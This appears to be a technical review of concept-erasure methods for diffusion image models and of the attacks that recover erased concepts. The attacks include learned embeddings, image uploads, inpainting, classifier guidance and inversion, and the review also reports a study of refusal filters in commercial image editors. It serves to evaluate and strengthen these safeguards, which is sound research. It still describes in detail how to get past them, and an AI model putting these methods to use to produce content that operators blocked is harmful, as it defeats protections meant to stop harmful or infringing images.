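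Erasing more words doesn't solve the problem. In *STEREO*, Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) erased "church" and its synonyms, but textual inversion still got the model to generate churches.

A small experiment in *SuMa* (Nguyen, Tran and Pham, 2025) suggests why. The researchers ran textual inversion on unedited Stable Diffusion for five concepts and kept many vectors from the later part of each search, all of which produced the concept. They picked one at random and erased it with Concept Ablation, which trains a model to treat a narrow concept such as "grumpy cat" as a broader one such as "cat". The other vectors, whose cosine similarity to the erased one ranged from 0.6 to 1, also stopped working. But a new search on the edited model soon found working vectors, with a similarity of only 0.3 to 0.4 to the old ones.

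Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that a concept corresponds to a subspace spanned by several independent directions, and that erasing one vector affects only vectors whose similarity to it is above about 0.6. The threshold may not hold for other models or methods, but the general picture is plausible and explains why synonyms help so little, since they probably lie close to the word that the edit already covers.

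### The first broad test

Pham and colleagues ran searches of this kind against all seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. Across ten object classes, the average recognition rate for the erased class rose from 9.89% when the prompt named the class to 57.94% with learned vectors, compared with 77.9% for the unedited model. The rate rose from 0.2% to 60.1% with ESD and from 2.9% to 59.4% with UCE. For art styles, 50 people rated how well generated pictures matched an artist's real work on a scale from one to five, and the average rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7 with learned vectors.

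The results varied widely between classes. Forget-Me-Not, one of the seven methods, reduces the model's attention to the concept's words. Learned vectors recovered parachutes from its models 93.4% of the time but never recovered churches. Some low scores are poor evidence that the knowledge is gone, because the classifier recognised a cassette player in only 6.4% of the unedited model's attempts. But it usually recognised churches in the unedited model's pictures, so the classifier can't explain the church result. Either the edit damaged the model's knowledge of churches, or the search failed for some other reason.

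A search can fail even when the model still knows the concept. Negative prompting and Safe Latent Diffusion don't change the weights, so a model using them certainly still knows the concept, but standard textual inversion failed against both. It optimises the denoiser's plain prediction, whereas these methods act later, when the program combines predictions to guide the picture. Pham and colleagues rewrote the search to account for the altered guidance, and recognition then reached 76.2% for negative prompting and 79.5% for Safe Latent Diffusion, the highest averages of the seven methods. Someone who ran only the standard search could have concluded that these two methods removed concepts most thoroughly.

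### Vectors that work in both models

Pham and colleagues also tested the other direction. They put vectors learned on models edited to remove Van Gogh's style into the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 and got pictures in his style. An optimiser with full access to a network can sometimes find an input that exploits a peculiarity of that network. But a vector that relied on a peculiarity introduced by the edit would have no reason to work in the original model. Since these vectors do work there, the edited and original models must still respond to them in much the same way.

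Pham and colleagues take this as further evidence that erasure merely remaps the concept among the text vectors. But in the simplest kind of remapping, the edit only moves the concept to a new input vector, which should fail to produce the concept in the original model. In the two-dimensional example, the input $(2, -1.73)$ produces the concept after the edit, but the unedited matrix returns it unchanged, as something else. A vector that produces the concept in both models is more likely to be an existing input for the concept that the edit never covered.

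Nguyen and colleagues edited only the cross-attention layers, but their edit covered several learned vectors at once instead of a single name. A new search still recovered the concept from the edited model, using a vector that did not produce it in the original. The two findings are compatible because a narrow edit leaves existing vectors for the concept working, while a broader one may disable them and create new ones as a side effect.

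Transfer can't show whether the vector itself contains some of Van Gogh's style, because the original model can already produce that style. In a small experiment, Pham and colleagues found that textual inversion worked much worse on a model that had never been trained on the concept.

### Which model the vector comes from

M-ErasureBench, which Weng and colleagues released in December 2025, separates two situations that earlier tests mostly did not distinguish. The person searching for a vector may have access to the erased model, or may have only the unedited model and hope that the vector also works on the erased one. The benchmark tests both situations, along with text prompts and "inverted" latents (starting noise computed from a picture).

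Weng and colleagues used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten classes, including airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The original model generated 150 reference pictures per class, and the team learned a separate vector from each. They used an object detector to measure the concept reproduction rate, the share of new pictures that contained the erased concept.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
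|---|---|---|---|
| The concept's name | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Vector learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Vector learned on the unedited model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |

The difference between the last two rows fits the idea of a subspace. A search on the unedited model probably ends near the concept's ordinary embedding, which the edit covers fairly well. A search on the erased model gains nothing there, so it has to end elsewhere. Weng and colleagues also added slight noise to the reference pictures before learning vectors on the unedited model. This raised the rate for ESD from 41.2% to 74.0% and for UCE from 35.7% to 54.2%, while Receler's barely changed. They attribute the rise to drift in the vectors' meaning, which may have moved the vectors outside the region the edits cover.

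Weng and colleagues say that full access to the erased model is rarely realistic. That is reasonable for a model behind a website, but for published weights the relevant figures are those around 90%. The weaker test is also a limited practical threat, because someone who can learn vectors on the unedited model could ask that model for an airplane. The test is mainly useful for showing how far an edit reaches beyond the concept's name.

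### Training against learned vectors

If a search can find the vectors that an edit missed, a developer can run the search first and train against the results. Receler does this with a small "eraser" module after each cross-attention layer, which adds only 0.37% to the size of the denoiser. One step of training looks for an extra piece of text-side input, $v$, that makes the erased model $\theta'$ behave like the original model $\theta$ when the prompt names the concept $c$:

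$$\min_v\; \mathbb{E}_{z_t, t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(z_t, t, [c; v]) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right].$$

The next step holds $v$ fixed and trains the eraser to suppress the concept in spite of it, using ESD's target. The two steps alternate. In Huang and colleagues' own tests, this adversarial training reduced the rate at which paraphrased prompts produced the concept from 26.3% to 17.6%. It also explains why Receler did best in M-ErasureBench, although at 56.0% it is still far from blocking learned embeddings.

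AdvUnlearn applies a similar idea to the text encoder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested it on four objects, including churches and parachutes. The strongest attack that used real words succeeded in 4% to 14% of cases, while learned vectors succeeded in 24% to 48%. For Van Gogh's style, the figures were 2% and 28%. Nguyen and colleagues later tested AdvUnlearn on the same version of Stable Diffusion and found that learned vectors succeeded in 83% of cases for Van Gogh. The teams used different prompts and perhaps searches of different strength. The gap between 28% and 83% suggests that a single success rate from this kind of test depends as much on the tester's search as on the model.

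RECE, which uses a formula to repeatedly find and erase new embeddings that evoke the concept, shows the same weakness more strongly. When Lu and colleagues searched for adversarial prompts made of existing tokens, they recovered the concept from RECE models only 7.2% of the time, compared with 26.8% for UCE. With vectors learned by textual inversion, the rate for RECE was 58.2%. The extra rounds of erasure seem to have made the concept harder to reach with existing tokens while leaving embeddings that textual inversion can still find.

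STEREO is much more resistant. Its developers treat erasure as a contest in which the model's weights $\theta$ should make the concept unlikely even under the worst input:

$$\min_\theta \max_v\; P(\text{concept appears} \mid \theta, v).$$

The first stage erases the concept, runs textual inversion on the result, erases the vector it finds, and repeats. Srivatsan and colleagues found that this produces a model that is very resistant but makes poor pictures, so they keep only the vectors. The second stage returns to the original model and erases the concept's name and all the collected vectors together. It also pulls the model's predictions towards ordinary "anchor" concepts to limit the damage.

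In Lu and colleagues' tests, textual inversion recovered the concept from STEREO models only 6.3% of the time, against 65.9% for ESD-x and 31.8% for ESD-u. Nguyen and colleagues tested how many vectors the second stage needs. Textual inversion succeeded 85.32% of the time with two vectors and 3.21% with three. This drop suggests that a few directions cover most of what this kind of search can reach, at least for the concepts they tried.

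STEREO's resistance considerably reduces picture quality, a loss that newer methods try to limit. SuMa, Nguyen and colleagues' own method, maps the learned vectors onto nearby, more general ones, so that a garbage truck becomes some other kind of truck. Learned vectors then succeeded 12% of the time for objects and 5% for Van Gogh, with picture quality close to the original model's. Li et al., in *AEGIS*, also report much lower attack success than earlier methods, with no loss of quality relative to them. They adjust the training step that protects other concepts whenever that step would work against the erasure.

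### Closing the route without removing the knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues write that erasing enough vectors together "eradicates the model knowledge of the concept". Their own method, SuMa, is a good reason to doubt this, because it blocks most learned vectors by training only the cross-attention layers. Resistance to textual inversion, like resistance to adversarial prompts, doesn't by itself show that a method has removed anything from the rest of the image network.

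The result does show that the text path is harder to use, so a website that lets users upload their own embeddings would be much safer with STEREO than with UCE. A determined user with the weights would need a better search or another kind of input. But a better search may exist, as it did for negative prompting, and developers mostly test these methods against the same kind of search that they used in training.

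Methods that perform similarly against learned vectors can perform differently against other inputs. Gradient ascent and STEREO both resist learned vectors well. Lu and colleagues then had the original model carry out the first 10 of 50 denoising steps before the erased model took over, and the concept was recognisable in 3.2% of finished pictures after gradient ascent and 21.2% after STEREO. Receler had limited learned vectors to a 56.0% success rate, but it reproduced the concept in more than 90% of pictures when Weng and colleagues started from inverted latents and left the prompt empty.

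## Reference images, starting images and inpainting

Ordinary users can also start from an existing image instead of fresh noise. Many image products can redraw an uploaded photograph, borrow its subject or style for a new picture, or fill in a region the user brushed out. The upload supplies information the user doesn't have to put into words, so the prompt may contain nothing for a text-side edit to act on.

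### Starting from a noised picture

The simplest image-to-image tools skip the early part of sampling. They compress the uploaded picture into a latent $z_0$, add noise with the formula from training, $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, and run the remaining denoising steps.

If the program starts where $\bar\alpha_t = 0.25$, the formula becomes $z_t = 0.5\,z_0 + 0.87\,\epsilon$. The noise is stronger than the picture at any single position, but it averages out over an area. Across a block of 4 by 4 latent positions, which covers 32 by 32 pixels in Stable Diffusion, the average noise shrinks to about 0.22, while a tone shared by the whole block stays at 0.5. The outline of a church against the sky would therefore survive fairly well, but most of the detail in its stonework would be lost.

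The denoiser then fills in the missing detail using the user's prompt, which might only be "in the snow". An edit tied to the word "church" has no effect with that prompt. The result depends on how much of the outline survived and on what the denoiser predicts from a noisy outline of that kind. Text-side methods mostly don't change that prediction.

Editing a picture by adding noise often overwrites details or changes what objects are, as Weng and colleagues point out. Many editing tools therefore compute the starting noise from the picture itself (inversion), which preserves much more of the picture.

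In *ACE*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested erased models with LEDITS++, a tool of this kind. They erased ten cartoon characters from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. A different model generated 15 pictures of each character, and the erased models then made 11 edits to each picture, such as adding sunglasses. The first two columns of figures in the table give the CLIP similarity between the result and the character's name. The last column gives LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look and is 0 for identical pictures.

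| Model | New pictures, from the name | Edited pictures | Visible change made by editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.301 | 0.308 | 0.063 |
| ESD | 0.227 | 0.306 | 0.042 |
| RECE | 0.176 | 0.300 | 0.066 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.166 | 0.310 | 0.011 |
| ACE | 0.175 | 0.274 | 0.168 |

ESD, RECE and AdvUnlearn all lowered the similarity considerably when the prompt named the character, but hardly at all when the program edited an existing picture. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because such methods train the model's predictions for prompts that name the character, and an instruction to add sunglasses doesn't name it.

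These figures can mislead because an uploaded picture of Mickey Mouse already looks like Mickey Mouse, and a program that returned it unaltered would also score about 0.30. AdvUnlearn barely changed the pictures, and it couldn't edit pictures of other characters either, so its 0.310 probably reflects a broken editor more than surviving knowledge of the character. But ESD and RECE plainly failed to block edits such as putting sunglasses on Mickey Mouse, which matters if a company doesn't want its product to make them.

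### Steering every prompt away from the concept

Wang and colleagues' own method, ACE, tries to protect edited pictures by changing the prediction under the null prompt as well as the one under the concept's name. Write $u$ for the original null prediction, $d$ for the direction towards the concept and $p$ for the prediction under some other prompt, such as "sunglasses". ACE trains the null prediction *towards* the concept, to $u + \eta d$. This looks like a mistake until we put it into the guidance formula:

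$$(u + \eta d) + \alpha\,\big[p - (u + \eta d)\big] = \big[u + \alpha(p - u)\big] - (\alpha - 1)\,\eta d.$$

The first bracket on the right is the ordinary guided prediction for "sunglasses". The second term pushes away from the concept for every prompt. With the usual $\alpha = 7.5$ and $\eta = 1$, the push is 6.5 times $d$.

This works only if $p$ does not change. If training also moves $p$ by $\eta d$, the same algebra leaves $+\eta d$, a small push towards the concept. Wang and colleagues noticed that the erasure tended to affect other prompts, so they added a penalty for changing the predictions for related concepts. With this penalty, the similarity for edited pictures fell from 0.285 to 0.274.

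That is still a modest result, covering about a quarter of the distance from the original model's 0.308 to the 0.175 that ACE reaches when the prompt names the character. Edits of other characters stayed at 0.303, so the effect was at least specific. The method is also hard to describe as removal, because the network has to predict the character under the null prompt to steer away from it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the character more likely to appear in pictures generated from the null prediction alone, and they add a correction to limit the risk.

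### Adding an image to a prompt that names the concept

Unlike Wang and colleagues, whose edits avoided the concept's name, two other teams kept the name in the prompt and added an image input. Text-side edits should work best when the prompt names the concept. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, tested ten erasure methods this way and found that text and image together restored erased concepts more reliably than attacks that altered only the text.

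In *REFORGE*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) did the same for six methods without using the erased models' weights. For parachutes, the average success rate rose from 29.25% with the prompt alone to 70.36% with an image as well, though the image may have supplied some of the parachute. The rate for MACE, a method that combines closed-form edits with small trained adapters, rose only from 6.66% to 11.11%. For Van Gogh's style, the plain prompt already worked on most of the erased models, so adding an image had less room to raise the rate.

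### Image prompts with their own matrices

Image-prompt adapters let a user generate a new picture that resembles a reference picture without copying its layout. They turn the reference picture into vectors that act like an extra prompt.

Earlier adapters added these vectors to the list of text vectors and sent both through the existing matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$. The results resembled the reference only loosely. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *IP-Adapter*, blamed the matrices, which had learned to handle text and so lost detail that only a picture contains. They gave the picture its own:

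$$\text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V + \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK'^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V', \qquad K' = W'_K\,c_{\text{img}}, \quad V' = W'_V\,c_{\text{img}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{img}}$ is a list of four vectors. CLIP's image encoder converts the reference picture into a single vector, and a small trained network expands it into those four. The first term is the ordinary cross-attention to the text, and the model adds the new second term to it. Ye and colleagues froze the original model and trained only the added parts, about 22 million parameters, on captioned pictures.

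This design implies that the reference picture bypasses prompt filters and edited text encoders, since it enters through CLIP's image encoder. The UCE and RECE edits don't apply to it either, because they rewrite $W_K$ and $W_V$, which appear only in the first term. The new matrices $W'_K$ and $W'_V$ began as copies of the original model's text matrices and were then trained on pictures, so the adapter's weights derive from the unedited weights that UCE changes. With one of the earlier adapters, the picture's vectors would have passed through UCE's edited matrices like any others, but the separate matrices that made image prompts more faithful also bypass the edit.

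Some other methods do affect the second term. Both terms share the queries $Q$, so an edit to $W_Q$ affects both. Changes to the denoiser's other layers, as in ESD-u, also affect both. Receler's erasers come after the cross-attention layers, so the combined output might pass through them. However, Receler trains them against text inputs, so they might not suppress a concept that comes from an image.

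Ye and colleagues also found that an adapter trained on one base model works on other models fine-tuned from that base. An erased model is, at least in form, one of these, so judging from the architecture, the adapter should work on it too. A successful test would need to be interpreted carefully, because the adapter contributes both a reference picture and weights trained on many other pictures.

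### Filling in a masked region

Inpainting keeps part of a picture and asks the model to supply the rest. With an ordinary denoiser, a program can do this by resetting the visible part at every step. Let $m$ be a mask that equals 1 inside the hole and 0 outside it. Then

$$z_t \;\leftarrow\; m \odot z_t + (1 - m)\odot\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon\right),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The hole keeps the model's own work in progress, and everything around it reverts to the uploaded picture with the right amount of noise for that step. Other models take the mask and the visible region as extra inputs. Either way, the denoiser's self-attention and convolutions carry information from the surroundings into the hole, and a text-side edit doesn't alter those layers.

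Lu and colleagues used inpainting to test the same seven erasure methods that they had tested with learned vectors. Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated pictures of each concept at 512 by 512 pixels, the team covered a central square of 225 by 225 pixels (about 19% of the area), and an erased model filled it in. The table also includes their full results for pictures that the original model started, running the first 5 or 10 of the 50 denoising steps. The inpainting column shows the CLIP similarity between the concept and the filled square alone, on a scale 100 times larger than Wang and colleagues'. The other two columns show the share of finished pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept.

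| Model | Similarity inside the filled square | Recognised after 5 original steps | Recognised after 10 original steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.5 | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| UCE | 26.9 | 42.7% | 62.1% |
| ESD-x | 26.8 | 37.8% | 54.8% |
| RECE | 26.3 | 36.5% | 45.4% |
| Task vectors | 25.9 | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 24.8 | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| ESD-u | 23.9 | 32.5% | 36.9% |
| STEREO | 22.7 | 3.2% | 21.2% |

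All seven methods made the filling less like the concept, with scores from 22.7 to 26.9, compared with 29.5 for the original model. It is hard to tell how much knowledge a score of 26 implies. Each method's scores had a standard deviation of about three points, which is most of the gap between the best and worst methods. There is also no score for a model that never learned the concept, and a filling that only continued the surrounding colours would presumably score some points.

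Lu and colleagues also ran their classifier on the whole inpainted picture, and it recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of cases, compared with 77.7% for the original model. These rates are much higher than those from ordinary prompts, but they are weak evidence of remaining knowledge because four fifths of each picture came straight from the original model. A church with a badly filled middle can still be recognised by its spire and roof. If anything, the drop from the original model's rate shows that a poor filling sometimes confused the classifier.

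In some cases, the pictures are more informative than the similarity scores, such as the *Starry Night* that the task-vector model completed. Gradient ascent and STEREO filled in little that made sense. Yet ESD-u scored below gradient ascent on similarity, even though Lu and colleagues consider ESD-u an avoidance method and gradient ascent closer to destruction. I would not rank the methods by scores this close. The inpainting test seems better at finding individual failures than at measuring how much knowledge a model has lost.

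### Finishing a picture that another model began

The completion test distinguishes the methods far more clearly. UCE and gradient ascent differed by nearly 60 percentage points when both started from latents that the original model had partly denoised for 10 steps.

Such a latent contains very little of the picture. Under Stable Diffusion's standard noise schedule, the picture has about a fifth of its full amplitude after 10 of 50 steps, and about an eighth after 5. The first steps mostly settle the layout, so the erased model has to produce nearly all the detail. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a model erased with UCE still produced Van Gogh's style after the original model had run only the first 5 steps.

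Lu and colleagues report that visual context recovered erased concepts from UCE, ESD-x and ESD-u models with the original prompt, without a search for a more effective one. The text-side edit was therefore active during the remaining steps. In the ESD models, guidance pushed away from the concept throughout those steps, but a faint starting image was often enough to outweigh it. Lu and colleagues conclude that these models still encode the concept and guide away from it only weakly.

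RECE models had resisted adversarial prompts well, but they completed nearly half of the pictures after 10 original steps. STEREO's completion rate rose sharply between 5 and 10 original steps, while gradient ascent's barely rose. STEREO may divert the early steps but leave a fair amount of the later process intact. These results may make gradient ascent look more effective than it is, since it also badly damaged unrelated concepts, and a model that draws everything worse will complete fewer churches.

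The completion test is hardly a practical threat, because it requires the original model, and anyone who has that model can run it for the other 40 steps. But an image-to-image tool also gives the erased model a noisy latent containing a picture, and the user only has to upload a photograph.

### Models that read text and pictures as one sequence

Newer editing models process the reference picture and the instruction together. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (2025) describes a transformer that joins their tokens into one sequence. In the first blocks, image and text tokens have separate weights but attend to each other. The next 38 blocks use the same weights for both. The model then discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens.

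A model like Kontext accepts images by design, so nobody has to attach an adapter. Jiang and colleagues explain that EraseAnything, an eraser for the text-to-image version of Flux, tunes the separate branch that handles the prompt. If a developer did the same to Kontext, the other branch would still process the reference image with its original weights.

Jiang and colleagues' own method, Z-Erase, has the same gap, because its weight update $\Delta W$ spares the image tokens:

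$$H'_{\text{img}} = H_{\text{img}}W, \qquad H'_{\text{txt}} = H_{\text{txt}}(W + \Delta W).$$

If Z-Erase were extended to an editing model that also took in a reference picture as image tokens, the erasure would leave the picture's queries, keys and values unchanged in the first block. In later blocks, they would change only through what the image tokens had picked up from the text, and an instruction such as "make it sunset" would probably pass on little about the erased concept. This is inferred from the equations, not measured, because Z-Erase is a method for text-to-image generation.

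*Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) does target edited pictures in these models. It corrects the model's predictions during sampling and leaves the weights unchanged. The paper combines this correction with FlowEdit, a tool for editing pictures with models such as Flux. It shows examples in which the combination removed a concept that was already in the source picture, but gives no success rate. None of the text-side edits would be expected to remove such a concept. Because the correction is in the sampling code, anyone who runs the weights can leave it out.

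### What deployed editors check

Companies that host an editing model can also inspect the uploaded picture before the model processes it. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how far companies do this. The study tested filters and refusals, so it shows where commercial services block requests, not what the models know.

The team took 660 pictures, half safe and half unsafe, from 11 risk categories including violence, hate and political content. They paired each picture with the same nine instructions, so any difference in results between safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures themselves. Some instructions were neutral, such as a request to improve the image quality, while others asked to hide sensitive content or to make the content more harmful.

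Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 87.1% of the harmful instructions, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini refused 81.6%. When an unsafe picture came with a neutral instruction, they refused only 24.2% and 22.4%. The picture made almost no difference when the instruction was harmful. Gemini, for example, allowed 13.1% of these requests with safe pictures and 12.7% with unsafe ones. With neutral instructions, the rates for safe and unsafe pictures differed by 13.6 percentage points for Gemini and 15.7 for GPT, so the picture did have some effect.

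Some of the text checks also seem shallow. GPT refused every request that used one harmful instruction but allowed a third of those that used another, although a moderation tool had scored the two as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that particular words trigger the refusals. The picture mattered most for sexual content, probably because detectors for it are the most mature.

A low refusal rate isn't always a fault. Yang and colleagues concede that it is debatable whether a service should refuse to brighten a violent photograph, which might come from a news report. Both services refused about a fifth of requests to hide sensitive content in unsafe pictures, though their operators presumably want such requests to succeed. The two models date from 2025, and newer ones may handle pictures differently.

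The team also tested two versions of Qwen Image Edit. Alibaba's hosted version blocked 12.0% of neutral edits to unsafe pictures. The downloadable version, which the researchers ran on their own machine, carried out every request in the benchmark, including the harmful ones.

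## Generation without text: inverted noise and outside classifiers

Someone who runs a model on their own machine can also leave the prompt empty. The two predictions in the guidance formula are then identical, so the bracketed term is zero and every step follows the null prediction $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, \varnothing)$ at any guidance scale. The resulting image could show almost anything the model has learned to generate.

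An edit could therefore block "church" and every synonym perfectly and still leave churches as common as ever in unprompted pictures. Few of those pictures are of churches, so getting one by chance might take thousands of attempts. But a separate classifier can steer the picture towards a church as it forms, without using text, or the model can start from noise that already leads to one.

### A classifier in place of the prompt

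The score of a prompted picture is the sum of the unconditional score and a classifier term. The text prompt normally supplies the classifier term, and a text-side edit cancels it. An ordinary classifier can supply the term instead if it can classify partly denoised pictures.

An invented example with one number per picture shows how this works. Suppose that ordinary pictures cluster around $x = -2$ and churches around $x = 2$, and that one picture in ten is a church:

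$$p(x) = 0.9\,\mathcal{N}(-2, 1) + 0.1\,\mathcal{N}(2, 1).$$

The score of a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance 1 is $\mu - x$. At $x = 0$, halfway between the clusters, the unconditional score is the weighted average of the two clusters' scores, $0.9 \times (-2) + 0.1 \times 2 = -1.6$. The unconditional model moves the picture away from churches because most pictures aren't churches.

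A perfect classifier for this distribution gives

$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + 9e^{-4x}}, \qquad \nabla \log p(c \mid x) = 4\,\big[1 - p(c \mid x)\big].$$

At $x = 0$ the probability of a church is 0.1, so the gradient is 3.6. Adding the unconditional score gives $3.6 - 1.6 = 2$, which is the score for churches alone at that point. The sum also equals the church score at every other $x$, so the guided samples follow the church distribution and centre on 2. The calculation never uses the word "church", so editing the model's response to that word doesn't change the result.

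Suppose instead that an edit has deleted churches, leaving only $\mathcal{N}(-2, 1)$ in the model. The same classifier still pushes to the right, but its push weakens as the picture becomes more recognisable. At $x = 1$ the classifier puts the probability of a church at 86%, and its gradient has fallen to 0.57. The unconditional score there is $+0.43$ in the intact model, which therefore moves the picture towards churches itself, but $-3$ in the edited model. In the edited model, the classifier's gradient and the model's score cancel near $x = 0.44$, so the samples gather there, well short of 2.

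In this example, the classifier starts the picture and the model's own knowledge completes it. Stronger guidance from the classifier makes a model with churches harder to distinguish from one without. If we multiply the gradient by ten, the samples from the model without churches gather near 1.16, and if we multiply it by about 332, they gather at 2. In a real image model, guidance that strong would probably ruin the picture long before it produced a convincing church. Still, success with strong guidance is weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than success with gentle guidance.

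### Tests with outside guidance and added noise

Lu and colleagues tried this on erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They trained a small classifier on noisy latents to estimate the probability that a latent contained the concept. At each denoising step, they computed the change to the latent that would most reduce $-\log p(c \mid z_t)$, the classifier's error when the correct label is "concept present". This change points in the direction of the classifier term in the score.

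Another, simpler test changes the sampler to add extra random noise at every step. The prompt still names the concept, so the text-side edit stays active throughout. The noise moves the latent off the path it would otherwise follow under the edited model, and the model may then reach the concept from a different point.

The table gives the share of pictures in which a separate classifier recognised the concept, as Lu and colleagues measured it.

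| Model | Added noise | Outside classifier | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 21.9% | 45.6% | 75.6% |
| ESD-x | 30.7% | 47.8% | 73.3% |
| RECE | 13.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| Task vectors | 11.0% | 30.2% | 35.1% |
| STEREO | 1.1% | 5.8% | 20.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 2.7% | 3.7% | 4.1% |

With both changes, the models edited with UCE and ESD-x produced the concept almost as often as the unedited model, which did so 78.0% of the time. More surprisingly, the outside classifier raised the rate for models edited with task vectors to 30.2%, from 6.2% with textual inversion. A developer who relied on textual inversion would have thought that task vectors removed the concept nearly as thoroughly as gradient ascent.

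The classifier learned from examples of the concept, so it might have supplied some of the detail in the pictures. But the team used the same approach on every model, and it recovered almost nothing from the one altered by gradient ascent. If the classifier could produce a church on its own, more churches should have appeared there. This suggests that most of the recovered detail in the UCE and ESD-x pictures came from those models. The comparison isn't a clean control, though, because gradient ascent had also damaged the model's ability to draw unrelated things.

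The noise test is attractive as evidence because random noise contains no information about churches, but Lu and colleagues ran it at six noise levels and kept the best picture. Choosing one picture in six adds at most 2.6 bits of information, but it can raise the success rate a lot. Plain prompts with a single attempt had produced the concept in up to 4.4% of pictures, depending on the method. If each noise attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 22% of the time, which is about the figure for UCE. The noise-only figures are therefore hard to distinguish from the effect of repeated attempts, although the methods can still be compared with each other because each had six attempts.

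Lu and colleagues point out that added noise can recover a concept, such as churches, when textual inversion fails. But on UCE models, textual inversion was far more successful on average, at 71.2% compared with 21.9% for added noise. The noise test is valuable mainly because it takes little compute and needs neither example pictures nor a search for special inputs.

### Running the sampler backwards

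The starting noise can also determine what the picture shows, in place of the prompt. Some samplers add no fresh noise along the way, so each starting latent leads to exactly one picture. If a particular photograph of a church corresponds to some starting latent, inversion should find that latent by running the sampler backwards from the photograph.

One backward step with an empty prompt has the form

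$$z_t = a_t\,z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \varnothing),$$

where the noise schedule fixes the numbers $a_t$ and $b_t$. The program knows the cleaner latent $z_{t-1}$ and wants the noisier one, $z_t$. Unfortunately $z_t$ appears on both sides, because the program needs the model's prediction for a latent it hasn't found yet. Standard inversion uses the prediction for $z_{t-1}$ instead, on the assumption that neighbouring latents get similar predictions. Each substitution introduces a small error.

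After reaching the starting latent, the program runs the same erased model forwards, again with an empty prompt. The test succeeds if the concept appears in the result.

Weng and colleagues included this test in M-ErasureBench. Using the erased model, they inverted the same reference pictures as in their tests of learned embeddings. The concept reappeared in 92.9% of pictures from ESD models, 94.9% from UCE models and 94.4% from Receler models, so Receler's adversarial training made no difference here.

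They also repeated the test with words in the prompt. With the prompt "image", the rate stayed above 70% for all three methods. With the concept's own name, it fell further but stayed above 50%. Naming an object makes it more likely to appear in an ordinary model's images, but made it less likely here because the edits respond to the name.

### Comparing the null predictions of two models

In another version of the test, Weng and colleagues used the unedited model to invert the pictures into latents, then generated images from those latents with the erased model. With an empty prompt, the concept appeared 95.2% of the time with UCE, 79.0% with Receler and 57.3% with ESD.

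This version helps test the filtering hypothesis of Pham and colleagues, which implies that an edit should leave the null prediction close to what it was. A starting latent from one model leads another model to the same picture only if their null predictions roughly agree along the whole path. For UCE, it made no difference which model supplied the latent, so the edit seems to have barely changed the null prediction, as we would expect from a formula that rewrites only the text matrices.

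ESD's lower figure suggests that its training changed the null prediction as a side effect, but this didn't remove the concept. When Weng and colleagues computed the latents on the ESD model itself, the rate returned to 92.9%. The model could still generate airplanes and cats, but from different latents.

### Correcting the errors in inversion

*TINA* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that standard inversion was too inaccurate to bring back an artist's style. Inverting a Van Gogh picture with his name in the prompt failed because the erased model counteracted the name. With an empty prompt, the result looked more like the original picture, but small errors accumulated over the steps and the style was lost.

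This is consistent with the high rates in M-ErasureBench. Weng and colleagues used an object detector, which can recognise an airplane in a fairly rough copy, whereas accumulated errors destroy fine detail such as Van Gogh's brushwork.

TINA deals with the errors by treating each backward step as an equation to solve. It starts with the standard estimate of $z_t$, then adjusts it until the two sides of the formula agree, keeping the prompt empty and the weights fixed. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) added a penalty for latents whose overall size is far below that of a properly noised picture, because without it the search could succeed even on a network with random weights.

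Xiang and colleagues tested TINA+ on twelve erasure methods, with eight methods in each of the tests on objects, Van Gogh's style and explicit content. They used 50 pictures for each object and 50 for Van Gogh. They compared TINA+ with five text-based tests, the strongest of which uses an optimiser to search for adversarial prompts. For "church", TINA+ succeeded in 89.5% of cases on average, compared with 49.75% for the strongest text-based test. For Van Gogh's style the averages were 66.8% and 46.9%, and for explicit content they were 91.7% and 57.5%.

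Five of the methods appear in both the church and the Van Gogh tests. The SPM method, which is new here, erases a concept by adding a small adapter to the model.

| Model | Church, adversarial prompts | Church, TINA+ | Van Gogh, adversarial prompts | Van Gogh, TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-Me-Not | 98% | 92% | 56% | 70% |
| SPM | 94% | 90% | 88% | 74% |
| ESD | 66% | 90% | 32% | 60% |
| STEREO | 10% | 78% | 0% | 46% |
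| AdvUnlearn | 8% | 92% | 2% | 68% |

Adversarial prompts sometimes did better than TINA+, slightly on churches for the two weakest erasure methods and clearly on Van Gogh for SPM. The main difference is that their success depends heavily on the erasure method, while TINA+'s success on churches hardly does. Years of work on resisting adversarial prompts reduced their success rate from nearly 100% to about 10%, but most of that work had little effect on inversion.

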